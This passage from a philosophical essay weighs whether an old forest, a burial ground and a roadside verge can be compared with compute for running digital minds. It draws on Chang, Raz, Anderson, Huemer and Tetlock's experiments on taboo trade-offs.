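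Ruth Chang, in her own chapter for Andersson and Herlitz, objects that vagueness is too easy to get rid of. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and no question about his baldness remains. But if the official stipulates that 200 million minds count as "better" than the forest, what to do about the forest is as open a question as before. Chang argues that the same holds when the stakes are low. Her example is a teacher who has to judge which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful, where an arbitrary ruling still doesn't settle the question.

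A defender of vagueness could reply that "better" is a special case, because people can't change what they ought to do by redefining a word. Chang answers that this would then be a new phenomenon that needs its own explanation. Her objection shows that the comparison with baldness is incomplete, but it doesn't refute Broome's point about gradation.

Raz would call the forest and the minds incomparable, as he did the two careers, while Chang would call them on a par. The difference matters to Chang because she holds that a justified choice requires some comparison between the options. On her view, a choice between the forest and the minds could therefore be justified if they are on a par, but not if they are incomparable.

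### One mind at a time

Chang's chaining argument is meant to show that parity exists. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem equally creative. Talentlessi, an imaginary and dreadful sculptor, is obviously less creative than Mozart and so comparable with him. A series of small improvements, each in a single respect, would eventually make Talentlessi as good as Michelangelo. Chang finds it very hard to believe that any one of these improvements could turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't. If none can, Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart too. Since he is neither better, worse nor equal, there must be a fourth relation, which Chang calls parity.

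For the forest, the chain starts with an offer of one mind. The forest is better, so the two are comparable. The offer then grows by one mind at a time. If one extra mind can never make a comparable offer incomparable, then after 199,999,999 additions the forest is still comparable with 200 million minds. If the small-improvement argument was also right that none of the usual relations holds between them, the forest and the 200 million minds are on a par.

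This argument resembles the sorites, or paradox of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so there are no heaps. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the resemblance is serious. Chang had noticed it and argued that hard comparisons are not borderline cases of "better", but Elson replies that this rules out only one kind of vagueness. There might be a band of sculptors who are incomparable with Mozart, with blurred edges, so that some sculptors are neither clearly comparable with him nor clearly incomparable. Chang's premise about small steps would then seem as compelling as the one about grains of sand, and would be as unreliable. If the edges are sharp instead, comparability ends at a single step, which contradicts Chang's premise. She would then need an independent argument for the premise, and the chain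 would add nothing.

Elson does not claim to have refuted parity. We know the heap argument fails because we know there are heaps, but nobody can claim to know in the same way that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

The forest version makes the difficulty easier to see, because similar reasoning leads to a conclusion Chang can't accept. It is also hard to believe that one extra mind could turn an offer worse than the forest into one that isn't. But if no single mind could do that, the forest would be better than any number of minds. On Chang's view, the offers do change at some point from being worse than the forest to being on a par with it. She therefore has to explain why one extra mind can make that change but can't make an offer incomparable with the forest.

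So the chaining argument doesn't establish parity, and vagueness is the simpler explanation because everyone already accepts that words like "better" are vague. The question is still open, but the official doesn't have to wait for an answer. On the views of Broome, Raz and Chang alike, she can be torn between the forest and 200 million minds without having miscounted anything, and none of these views gives her grounds to say that the forest is definitely worth more.

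### The forest outranks any number of minds

An official who says that the forest is worth more than any number of minds is ranking the two. Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexical priority, a term from John Rawls. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only among words that share a first letter. If forests have lexical priority over minds, a planner compares forests first and considers minds only to break a tie.

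James Griffin described a strong and a weak version, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out both. In the strong version, which he called trumping, any amount of one good, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. If pines trumped happy lives, one hectare of pines would be worth more than a trillion such lives. Few people believe this about pines, though some might believe it about the burial ground.

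The weak version, discontinuity, comes in two forms. In one, enough of the higher good outranks any amount of the lower. The official might think that no number of minds could make up for losing the last 5,000 square kilometres of forest, which its species need to survive, but still be willing to trade the rest hectare by hectare. In the other, once there is enough of the lower good, any amount of the higher outranks any further amount of the lower. She might think that if trillions of minds already live around the Sun, each remaining hectare on Earth outranks any number of additional minds.

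That claim about Earth is attractive, but it implies that whether a hectare is worth more than 200 new minds depends on how many minds live elsewhere, even though the choice doesn't affect them. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that, given modest assumptions, a similar conflict arises whenever some quantity of one good is better than any quantity of another. People who hold such views can't also hold that we may compare two outcomes while ignoring everyone whose existence and welfare are the same in both.

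*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) lists John Stuart Mill and Derek Parfit as defenders of lexical priority. Mill's claim that intellectual pleasures are superior to bodily ones is usually read this way. Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music, an example that would appeal to someone defending heritage.

Most people find it obvious that we shouldn't kill an innocent person to spare any number of people a mild headache. But this example does little to help the forest's defenders, because it gives priority to a life. If the digital minds have good lives, the forest's defenders have to argue that the forest takes priority over 200 million lives.

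### A one-in-a-billion risk

Lexical priority is hardest to defend when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a company offers to build the server halls in an empty desert, where they would run 200 million minds. A power line to the site would pass near the forest, with a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a fire that destroys all of it. Rejecting the project would avoid that risk, but the minds would not exist.

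If any loss of forest, however small or unlikely, outranks any gain in minds, the official must refuse. She would then give up 200 million lives to avoid an expected loss of 10 square metres of forest (one billionth of 10,000 square kilometres), which is a fifth of the area that one mind would need.

She would have to do the same everywhere. Almost anything a government does, from repairing a road to holding an election, slightly changes the chance of a forest fire. Minds were supposed to count when two options were equally good for the forests, but that would never happen.

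Giving the forest infinite value makes matters worse. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that would each cure a patient but have a 20%, 1% or one-in-100-million chance of killing him. If death is infinitely bad, each drug has an infinitely bad expected result, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. A planner can avoid this by scoring forest and minds separately and comparing the forest scores first. She will then prefer the smaller risk to the forest, but will still give up 200 million lives to remove the last billionth of that risk.

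*Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* also applies the idea to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change. Anyone who applies it this way needs to keep tiny risks of such harms from dominating decisions.

Huemer considers letting the priority apply only when a loss is certain, but this would make it useless, because nothing is ever certain. The more natural repair is a threshold. The official could ignore any chance below, say, one in a million of losing the forest, and refuse any project with a higher chance, whatever its benefits. The desert project would then go ahead.

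But suppose a company proposes a larger project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the forest. The official must refuse it, whatever it offers. The company then applies instead for 2,000 separate projects, each running 100,000 minds with a one-in-two-million chance of destroying the forest. Each risk is below the threshold at which she would consider it, so she approves them all. If the risks are independent, the combined chance of losing the forest is almost exactly one in a thousand, the same risk she had to refuse in a single project. If the company keeps applying and she keeps approving, the forest will more likely than not be gone after about 1.4 million projects.

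Huemer makes the same point with two actions. If each is permissible whether or not you do the other, it should be permissible to do both. A risk threshold violates this principle whenever two risks are each just below it but together exceed it.

Applying the threshold to the whole programme would stop the company in the example, but the official then has to say what counts as one programme. Two companies that have never heard of each other could together exceed the threshold. If she adds up everything that might ever harm the forest, the total will be above one in a million before anyone proposes a server hall, and she'll be back to refusing everything.

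Smith suggests a more ingenious repair, which is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. A fire that could start only if several safety systems failed at once would be abnormal, and would call for an explanation if it happened. Abnormality doesn't add up as probability does, because a fire caused by any one of 2,000 such failures would be no more normal than a fire caused by the least abnormal of them. Splitting the project therefore makes no difference. But the official might also have to ignore the danger from 1.4 million projects, even though a fire would then be more likely than not.

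She could also give up infinite differences and let each extra mind add less value than the one before. Suppose the first adds 1 unit, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on. The total never reaches 2, so if the forest is worth 3 units, no number of minds can be worth more. Yet a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the forest lowers expected value by only 3 billionths of a unit, so the desert project goes ahead. This handles risk very well, but, as Smith points out for headaches, it gives different weights to the welfare of different individuals. The 200-millionth mind would count for practically nothing, though its life might be as good as the first one's.

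We could ask the official whether she would give up 200 million lives to remove a one-in-a-billion risk to the forest. If she says yes, she believes in absolute priority and accepts its consequences. If she says no, she is either using a threshold, in which case she should consider the 2,000 projects, or weighing the forest against the lives. If she is weighing them, her answers about risk imply an upper limit on how much she values the forest. For example, if she goes by expected value, counts each mind equally, and would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the forest for 200 million minds, she values the forest at no more than 200 billion minds.

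### Nobody may make the trade

The official may have no view about which side is worth more. Suppose someone offers a judge a bribe and promises to give all the money to a children's hospital. She may well think the donation would do more good than an honest verdict, but she still refuses because judges may not sell verdicts, whatever the amount. Raz calls such a rule an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

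An official could treat the burial ground in this way. Perhaps 200 million good lives would be better than a field of old graves, but if the graves belong to the families of the dead, it isn't her decision. Smith similarly mentions that enough headaches might be worse in total than a death, and that killing someone to prevent them might still be wrong. Raz and Elizabeth Anderson go further and claim that refusing to trade certain goods is part of what gives them their value, but a person can respect the families' right without believing that.

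Rights and rules differ in who can waive them. If the families have a right to the burial ground, they can consent to the clearing, and they may name a price. If a rule forbids disturbing the dead regardless of consent, no one can permit the clearing. An official who says a place is "not for sale" could mean either, so a developer should ask whether the owners would be allowed to sell.

A ban on trading is easy to confuse with absolute priority, because both lead the official to refuse to trade forest for any number of minds. To tell them apart, suppose someone else is about to clear two hectares of forest, and the official can stop them only by clearing one hectare herself. She should clear it if preserving as much forest as possible has absolute priority, but if she is forbidden to clear forest, she should refuse, even though two hectares will be lost. People who think only about outcomes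 find this refusal perverse, though most of them would hesitate to kill one person to stop someone else from killing two.

We could also ask her about a case in which nobody makes the trade. Lightning burns down the forest, and years later a company runs 200 million happy minds on the site. If she gives the forest absolute priority, she must say the world is worse than it was, but if she objects only to the trade, she can say it is better and still insist that nobody would have been entitled to start the fire.

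A rule about actions avoids some of the difficulty with risk. If the rule forbids deliberately clearing the forest, a company that puts up a power line isn't breaking it, even if the line might cause a fire. But the official may not know whether a particular action is forbidden. Suppose a field beside the burial ground has a 1% chance of containing unmarked graves. If any chance of disturbing the dead is enough to forbid digging, she can hardly allow anyone to dig anywhere. If she picks a threshold, a developer can divide the field into plots small enough that each one's chance of containing graves falls below it. Huemer raises this problem for bans on punishing the innocent, since any court that convicts people will sometimes convict innocent people.

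Many people who accept such rules also think the rules give way when enough is at stake. The official might refuse to move the graves for 200 minds but agree to move them for 200 million. She would then have something very like a price, although it would measure how much it takes to override the families' right, not how much the graves are worth. If she holds the rule without exceptions, the people who favour the minds can fairly ask her why the right is so strong. She can't answer that the graves are worth more than the minds, because she has declined to compare them.

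A single refusal can contain more than one of these claims. The official might say that the pines and the minds can't be valued in a common unit, and that the families have a right to the graves. A developer could then negotiate over the pines but would need the families' consent for the burial ground.

| What she claims | Question to ask her | Answer that reveals the claim | What the claim permits |
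|---|---|---|---|
| There is no common unit | Would you clear one hectare of pines for a billion good lives? | Yes, but I can't say how much better that would be | Trades judged case by case, without a constant exchange rate |
| There is no ranking | If neither side is better, would one more mind settle it? | No, and nor would a million | Either choice, as far as the values go, within the band of unranked offers |
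| The forest outranks any number of minds | Would you give up 200 million lives to remove a one-in-a-billion risk to the forest? | Yes | Clearing one hectare of forest to save two; running minds only where this puts no forest at risk |
| Nobody may make the trade | Would you clear one hectare to stop someone else clearing two? | No, I may not clear it | Thinking the minds worth more; trading if those who hold the right consent |

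## Whether forests and heritage would lose their value by having a price

Some philosophers think that an official who put a price on the burial ground would be doing something worse than breaking a rule. On their view, being incomparable with money is part of what makes friendship the good it is, so a friendship that someone would weigh against money is no longer a friendship. This claim is called constitutive incommensurability, although it is about incomparability. If it also holds for graves and forests, working out their price in compute could itself destroy the kind of value they have.

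An earlier form of the idea appears in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which distinguishes having a price from having a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with a dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant would not have agreed with people who call a forest priceless, because he reserved dignity for beings capable of morality. On his view, the forest, a roadside verge and even the soil of the burial ground would all have a price. A digital mind that could act on moral reasons would have a dignity, whatever it ran on. It would be wrong to treat such a mind as a mere tool, but the official would have no obvious reason to clear the forest to create more of them.

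### A friend and a million dollars

Anyone who wants to protect the forest or the graves themselves needs a different argument, and an influential one comes from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Its subject is friendship. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, sets it out in order to reject it, and begins with an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with a woman named Eve. Raz's argument about offers of this kind has four steps:

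1. People refuse money for a friend and resent the suggestion that they might take it. Social conventions make this response part of what friendship is, so someone who would happily take the money has some other kind of relationship.
2. The refusal has a symbolic meaning. Burning a flag expresses anger at a country, and refusing the million expresses how highly one values the friend.
3. The refusal can have this meaning only because of what the person believes about friendship and money. Believing that money is better, or that the two are equally good, would show no special regard for friends. Someone who believed that friendship is better should be glad to buy a friend, and people aren't. The only belief left is that friendship and money are incomparable.
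4. Someone who lacks this belief therefore cannot have friends.

The conclusion holds only for some people. Raz thinks that a man who says money matters more to him than friends is neither mistaken nor doing wrong, but that he can't have friends. Friendship and money may be comparable for him, though they are incomparable for people who have friends, and there is no neutral standpoint from which to ask who is right.

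Raz recognizes that people often give up friends for money, as when they move away for a better-paid job and the friendship fades, and that nobody is indignant. He argues that work and companionship are both ingredients of a life, and people may choose their own balance between them, whereas taking cash to stop seeing someone treats the friend as for sale. Chang adds that many people would refuse any sum to let someone die, yet would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. Most would turn down a lump sum for exposing themselves to a carcinogen, but many accept higher wages for a job that exposes them to one. Raz doesn't excuse every indirect exchange, because the balance someone chooses can also show a lack of loyalty.

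### Selling a grave and moving away

Raz's argument is about companionship, but it can be extended to land, and it fits a burial ground quite well. Suppose a developer offers a family a new car for their great-grandmother's grave, where he wants to put a server rack. Most families would be offended. People learn from customs of mourning what they owe their dead, and a family that gladly took the car would seem not to have the usual relationship with the grave. Yet families also move to distant cities for work and let graves grow over, and hardly anyone resents that.

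An old forest is a mixed case. Some people who live beside one would find any offer for it insulting. But foresters have sold timber for centuries, and a forester who knows what an oak would fetch can love the wood at least as much as a visitor who doesn't. So in some places, valuing a forest doesn't require refusing to think about its price. By contrast, no custom forbids a council from swapping a hectare of roadside verge, say a strip of common grass five metres wide and two kilometres long, for a bus lane or for 200 minds. Neighbours would not understand a resident who found that offer insulting.

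It also matters who names the price. The billionaire's offer does no harm to the friendship with Eve. Likewise, a government could list the burial ground in its accounts at some figure without changing the families' relationship with their dead. On Raz's argument, the families would lose that relationship only if they themselves came to see the graves as comparable with money. Seeing the official figure often enough might lead people to think that way, but that is a psychological prediction, which Raz's argument doesn't establish.

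Raz's contrast between direct and indirect exchange rules out one way of giving something up, but apart from the point about loyalty, it doesn't limit how much is given up. This is awkward for anyone trying to save the forest. An official could refuse every offer of a set number of minds per hectare, and later approve a thirty-year regional plan with fewer trees and more server halls. The plan might insult nobody, even though just as many trees would come down and the same species could die out.

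### Worth more than a dollar

Chang grants, for the sake of argument, that friends must refuse the money and resent the offer, but she denies that they must believe friendship and money can't be compared. Suppose the billionaire offers one dollar. If Chang judges that her friendship with Eve is worth more than that, she has compared the two, and it would be absurd to conclude that she can't be Eve's friend.

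She also imagines someone who has never considered whether friendship is comparable with money. When a philosopher asks him, he thinks about it and says yes. It is hard to believe that this answer could show he never had any friends, though we might well conclude that if he had said he would swap a friend for a dollar. Friendship seems to depend on what people are prepared to do in a way that it doesn't depend on their opinions about value theory.

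Raz may have been misled by a second meaning of "incomparable". A critic who calls a pianist's Chopin incomparable means that it is far better than other people's, and believing that friends are incomparable in this sense does express high regard for them. But Raz needs the literal sense, in which neither thing is better. Chang points out that someone can believe a limerick and lift music are incomparable in this literal sense without revering either.

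If people think friends are better than money, it is still puzzling that they don't try to buy friends. Raz mentions a possible answer, which is that people may rank avoiding a direct exchange first, having the friend second and having the money third. Someone with this ranking would neither sell a friend nor buy one. Raz agrees that the ranking fits how people behave, but he denies that it is how they think. He observes that most people don't condemn those who give up friendship for money, as they would have to if they thought friendship was better.

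Chang replies that choosing money is sometimes a mistake. Someone who has food and shelter but no friends or luxuries, and who could get either equally easily, should choose friends. She also suspects that people are unwilling to buy friends mainly because it is impossible, since real concern for another person takes time to grow. If God offered a lonely yacht owner a life with a true friend in exchange for the yacht, the owner would be sensible to accept.

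These replies refute the claim that friends must hold a particular belief, but not the more modest claim that a friend would refuse some offers. In the burial ground case, a family can judge its graves to be worth more than a dollar, or more than one server rack, and go on tending them as before, so the comparison itself doesn't destroy heritage. But if the family would hand the graves over for a dollar, it has probably already lost whatever made them matter.

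### Respect and weight

Elizabeth Anderson also defends incomparability, without relying on the conventions of a particular society. In *Practical Reason and Incommensurable Goods* (1997), which Chang also discusses, she starts from the theory that to be valuable is to be something it is rational to value, with a favourable attitude such as love, awe or respect. On her view, there is no further fact about a thing's value that could make these attitudes correct. Likewise, a judgement that ranks two goods has merit only to the extent that it helps guide what people do and feel. If there is no good reason to compare two goods, no ranking of them is true, and they are incomparable.

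Anderson thinks comparing goods can be pointless because it is silly or boring, as compiling a guide to the ten billion greatest works of art would be, or because it sometimes makes more sense to leave room for whims and moods. The reason most relevant to the forest is that two goods can play such different roles in our thinking that comparing them is incoherent. Some goods have a weight, so we can add them up and prefer the larger total, while others have a status that calls for a certain kind of treatment. According to Anderson, someone torn between her mother's life and a friendship asks what she owes a mother and what she owes a friend, rather than weighing one against the other.

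Anderson (1993) argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality* that human life and environmental quality should not be treated as mere commodities, and that cost-benefit analysis ignores their roles in public life by treating them this way. An obvious target of this criticism is the willingness-to-pay survey, which Beckerman and Pasek write epitomises the attempt to value the environment like ordinary marketable goods.

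Anderson's later paper *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life* (2005) holds that living things have intrinsic value both as individuals and as parts of ecosystems and the whole biosphere. People who agree that nature has such value give different reasons for it. Some point to animals' capacity to suffer, some to certain animals' will and sense of their own future, and some to the health of the living system. These reasons can conflict. In Hawaii, for example, feral pigs are destroying rainforest, and environmentalists want to hunt them down, but defenders of animal rights think this violates the pigs' right to life. Anderson thinks that each side has identified a genuine value but that none has found a principle that does justice to them all. If she is right, the official has no single "value of the forest" to weigh against compute.

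Chang answers that comparisons which look pointless in the abstract can be useful to someone with a decision to make. For example, the judge of a youth art contest may have to decide whether a piece of doggerel is better than some subway graffiti. *What Money Can't Buy* generalises this reply, arguing that the reason for comparing two things also determines the respect in which to compare them, so anyone who can explain why she is comparing them can justify a judgement about them. The official in the forest case has a very good reason to compare, because somebody wants to clear the land and she has to give an answer.

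Anderson could say that the official needs a decision, not a ranking, and can reach one by asking what she owes to the forest, the families and the minds. Chang thinks this contrast assumes too much about what comparing involves. Comparing doesn't require a common unit. It needn't be about amounts either, since a Monet can be more beautiful than a child's finger painting because of the kind of beauty it has. Nor does comparing require maximising, since someone can rank the options and then choose one that is merely good enough.

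Chang is right that the official can compare the forest with the minds without doing these other things. The idea of a status is still useful as advice about how to think, and it applies differently to the three places. If any place has a status, a burial ground does. People owe it care, and nobody thinks that opening two new cemeteries makes it fine to dig up an old one. An old forest has a status as an ancient living place, but its timber, stored carbon and number of species can also be measured. The environmentalists Anderson describes already rank ecosystems, prizing rare and diverse ones above common and degraded ones, and the verge comes near the bottom. The status of its common grass probably requires only that people have some reason for destroying it.

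### What "emphatically better" means

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, her doctoral thesis, argues that there is no incomparability among the things people choose between. She therefore needs another explanation of why money seems so hopeless as a match for a friend. Her answer is that the friend is better, in a particularly strong way. Chang calls one good, A, emphatically better than another, B, when two conditions hold:

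- A is better than B.
- A is better than anything of the same type as B that is at least as good as B.

Suppose her friendship with Eve is better than a million dollars, and would still be better however many dollars the billionaire added. Then the friendship is emphatically better than the million. The size of his first offer makes no difference, because any two sums of money can be ranked. If the friendship is emphatically better than one dollar, it is better than any number of dollars.

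It would be simpler to give friendship lexical priority, so that any friendship is better than any amount of money, but Chang rejects this because some friendships are too slight. When she buys beef, she and her butcher ask about each other's children and exchange slightly forced remarks about the weather. She values this friendship of a sort, but it isn't better than a million dollars' worth of goods. Nor are three seconds of a human life obviously better than a lifetime of delicious food. A trivial example of a higher good can be worse than a large amount of a lower one. On her account, friendship is a higher type of good than money because some friendships are emphatically better than some sums of money, which doesn't require every friendship to be better than every sum.

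Her account fits the three places well, though she doesn't discuss them. A burial ground that families still visit and the last old forest of its kind could each be emphatically better than any saving on electricity. The verge corresponds to the butcher. An official who sells it for a bus lane hasn't admitted that every green place has a price, so a developer can't use the sale to argue that the forest must have one too.

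It is difficult to find where the verge ends and the forest begins, because meadows, copses and young woods lie in between. The problem of small steps from the chaining argument therefore returns. The official could plausibly say that the boundary is vague, but she would still have to decide what to do about a copse.

### Minds with no dead of their own

Digital minds might not share the customs that give graves their meaning, and a mind that can restore itself from a backup may have little use for cemeteries. If Raz's argument works for burial grounds as he thinks it does for friends, then graves and compute are incomparable for the families who take part in those customs. A digital mind that ranked compute above graves would be like the man who prefers money to friends. It would not be mistaken, but it couldn't have the families' relationship with the dead. In a negotiation, the digital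 mind would propose an exchange rate and the families would believe that none exists, without either side being wrong.

Digital minds may still have a reason to respect the graves. Raz (2001), in *The Practice of Value*, argues that some values exist only because social practices have sustained them. The excellence of opera did not exist before there were operas, and the same is true of intimate friendship. Once such a value exists, it "bears on everything, without restriction", and it survives even if the practice dies out, as the excellence of Greek tragedy has. The value of a burial ground presumably depends on practices in the same way. Digital minds would then have a reason to respect it even if they never buried anyone, just as a man without friends has a reason not to bribe other people to drop theirs. They could respect the graves without believing that the graves are incomparable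 with compute.

They could also understand why another burial ground couldn't replace this one. In *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, Raz (2001) discusses the prince in *The Little Prince*, who thinks his rose is unique until he finds a garden full of roses just like it. He learns that his rose matters to him because he watered and sheltered it. Raz concludes that a shared history gives things a personal meaning, distinct from the value anyone can recognise in them. The burial ground may have such a meaning for people who share a history with it, even if it looks like many others to an outsider.

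An old forest that nobody has ever visited is like the other roses, which the prince calls beautiful but empty. Nobody has a relationship with it, so selling it can't violate a relationship's conventions, and the argument from friendship does not apply. The forest can still be valuable. Raz thinks the beauty of sunsets and mountains doesn't depend on any social practice, though people need concepts from their culture to appreciate it. He does see little point in a value that nobody can appreciate, such as that of a novel destined never to find a reader, but this is less of a problem for an unvisited forest because someone could still go there. He makes another exception for "valuers", meaning people and any other beings who can appreciate what is valuable. Their value doesn't depend on a social practice either, so a digital mind that could appreciate things would matter whether or not any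 human custom had a place for it.

The unvisited forest fares better on Anderson's view. She holds that animals' claims on humans depend on the relations they can have with us. One way they can meet her basic condition is by being able to live peacefully apart from us in a separate habitat. The larger animals of a remote forest live this way, so they may have a claim not to be attacked or driven out. But she thinks only members of human society have claims to be provided for, because only a society can settle who must provide what for whom. On her view, wild dolphins whose food runs out have no right to be fed, although we might have other reasons to feed them.

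If the same rule applied to digital minds, those already living among humans might have a right to electricity, but minds that nobody has created yet would have no right to be provided for, whether with electricity or with land cleared of forest. Anderson was writing about animals, though, and minds that could argue, bargain and keep agreements might have a better case for membership than any dolphin. They could also make peace with humans more easily than a wolf could, unless they kept copying themselves until no agreement about land could last.

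### When compute is somebody's life

Chang explains that "money", throughout the argument about friends, stands for mere market goods, such as a new car, a luxury cruise or a fine meal. It does not cover money that would buy something of great intrinsic value. If a million dollars would pay for an operation to save her mother's life, then in that situation the million has the value of her mother's life.

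A digital mind may need compute as the mother needs the operation. If the billionaire's million is the only way to save her, his condition is still cruel, but Eve would be a poor friend if she answered it with indignation alone. Indignation would also be an inadequate answer if moving the graves from the burial ground were the only way to keep 200 existing minds running. The families might still refuse, and they might be right, but they could not dismiss the request as they would the offer of a car.

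Much of the compute on the cleared land might be used for less important things. Some might run ordinary software for humans, which is clearly a mere market good. Some might give existing minds more elaborate virtual houses, the digital equivalent of the cruise. Extra speed is harder to classify, because it adds to a life without saving one. If a mind's owner can store it and restart it later, even a period with no compute at all may be closer to a long sleep than to death.

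The nearest equivalent to creating new minds is a couple who need the million dollars to have a child. Their wish is much more serious than wanting a cruise, but no existing person will die if they don't get the money. How close their need comes to the mother's depends on how strong a moral reason there is to create happy lives.

The argument about friends and money also depends on what other sites are available. Suppose a desert could run the same minds, with electricity costing 10% more. At the earlier figure of 1,750 dollars a year for a one-kilowatt mind, using the forest would save 175 dollars a year per mind, or 35,000 dollars a year for a hectare with 200 minds. Only that money would depend on the choice of site, not the minds' lives, so the argument would apply to the forest as well as before. If every other site were full, each hectare of forest would be worth 200 lives to them,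 and the argument would hardly apply.

Emphatic betterness is also harder to defend when the alternative is lives rather than money. A person can enjoy only so many cars, so it is easy to believe that no number of them would make up for a friend. But each new mind has its own life to enjoy. Anyone who says that the burial ground is emphatically better than 200 running minds must also say that it is better than any number of good lives, which very few people would accept.

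Chang's examples of higher goods include human life. If a digital mind's life is also a higher good, the official has a higher good on each side, and calling one "higher" won't help her choose. The only guidance left is that a trivial instance of one higher good can be worse than an important instance of another. Chang's example is that equal access to good coffee is worth less than liberty of thought. By that standard, the official should give up the verge if even one good life depended on it. But the standard doesn't help her choose between the minds and the burial ground or the old forest, because none of these is trivial.

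## What experiments show about people who refuse to trade

Raz and Chang disagree about what a person must believe to have friends. Psychologists have studied how people react when someone proposes to trade a child, a vote or a forest for money, which is easier to observe. Philip Tetlock, who has led much of this research, borrowed the idea of constitutive incommensurability from Raz and shortened it to "to compare is to destroy". Experiments can show whether people blame others for making such comparisons and how firmly they refuse to make them themselves, but not whether comparing a grave with a car destroys the grave's value.

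### Why some trades offend

People buy and sell all day without offending anyone, so a theory of taboo trades has to explain why only some trades cause trouble. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, start from Alan Fiske's earlier theory that people organise their dealings with each other by four models. Each model allows a different kind of arithmetic:

- In communal sharing, a group holds something in common and nobody keeps count, as with clean air or a national park.
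- Authority ranking puts people or claims in order, as federal law comes before state law, without saying how far apart they are.
- Equality matching keeps things even, so people can add and subtract. Each citizen gets one vote.
- Market pricing uses ratios, which let people compare quantities of very different things, as a government does in its budget.

On this theory, a trade offends when it applies the rules of one model to something people think belongs under another. Buying a vote offends because it applies market pricing to something that belongs under equality matching. People usually react worst when someone puts a price on what a community shares. They mind the opposite mistake much less, and someone who shares what others expected to pay for may even seem nice.

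Cultures supply the rules for which of the four models applies to a particular case, and people try to handle new cases by analogy with familiar ones. Fiske and Tetlock observe that most Americans accept some duty to protect fellow beings from harm but argue over whether an owl counts as one. They could have the same argument about digital minds. At present, the most familiar analogy for a hall full of servers is probably a warehouse, which people are used to pricing.

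*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) classifies trades by what is on each side. A routine trade exchanges one ordinary good for another, such as money for a house. A taboo trade gives up a sacred value for an ordinary good, such as a great-grandmother's grave for a car. A tragic trade gives up one sacred value for another, as when moving graves is the only way to build a children's hospital.

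### Buying votes, organs and babies

For their first experiment, Tetlock and colleagues recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. They selected the 12 libertarians, 34 liberals, 30 conservatives and 14 Marxist socialists whose views were consistent. The students judged five routine purchases, including food, a house and a lawyer's services, and nine that the researchers expected to be taboo. The nine included votes, organs for transplant, adoption rights for orphans, and a substitute to serve your prison sentence.

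For each deal, the students rated on seven-point scales whether to allow it, how angry it made them, and how cruel, irrational or crazy a person would have to be to permit it. The researchers combined the answers into one outrage score, which averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones. Whether a trade is taboo depends a lot on who is judging it. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by either kind. Socialists were the most offended by the routine purchases, and liberals objected more than conservatives to paying for doctors and lawyers.

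The researchers also asked the students to help fight an imaginary ballot proposal that would legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half were asked before seeing the list of deals, and half afterwards. Both liberals (5.68 against 4.35) and conservatives (5.46 against 4.48) were keener to volunteer if they had already read the list. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing. They think that merely considering a taboo trade makes people feel contaminated, so they try to reaffirm their values. But they admit that the list may simply have made baby markets look like a more serious political threat, which would be a sensible reason to volunteer even for students who didn't feel contaminated.

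### The hospital administrator

In the second experiment, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, a hospital administrator. In the taboo versions, he could spend a million dollars to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or use the money for better equipment and for salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic versions, the hospital had one liver, and Robert had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old boy. The versions also differed in which option he chose and in whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and took a long time.

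When Robert chose between Johnny and the money, readers were far angrier if he chose the money (5.41) than if he saved the boy (2.45). When he chose between two boys, it hardly mattered which one he saved. The time he took mattered in both cases, but in opposite directions:

| What Robert had to choose between | Outrage if he decided quickly and easily | Outrage if he decided slowly and with difficulty |
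|---|---|---|
| A child's life and a million dollars | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life and another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Readers were least outraged when Robert quickly chose Johnny over the money (1.51). When he chose Johnny only after long thought, the outrage score rose to about 3.4, although the boy got his liver either way. Readers were also most inclined to want Robert sacked or punished, or to end a friendship with him, when he chose the money after long thought.

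Whenever Robert decided quickly in the story, he also found the decision easy, so the experiment can't show whether readers objected to the time he took or to the difficulty he felt. It is also debatable whether the money was an ordinary good, since the better equipment and doctors it could buy save lives too. Readers might have seen the choice as tragic if the story had named the patients who would be saved, but the description they reacted to mentioned one sick boy and a hospital budget.

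If people judge her as they judged Robert, an official who studies yields per hectare for a year and then keeps the forest might get more blame than one who refuses the developer in an afternoon. Officials seem to know this, and Fiske and Tetlock list their usual defences: delaying the decision, passing it to someone else, or describing it so vaguely that nobody notices the trade. They expect an honest explanation of the trade-off to be the least effective way to avoid conflict. *Coping With Trade-Offs* (Tetlock, 2000) tested something similar with politicians' statements about abortion. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in *Tetlock and Taboo*, the more fully politicians explained the conflicting values, the less their own side trusted them, and they didn't win over the other side either. Only people who were deeply torn about abortion preferred the fuller explanation.

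### Easy refusals and hard choices

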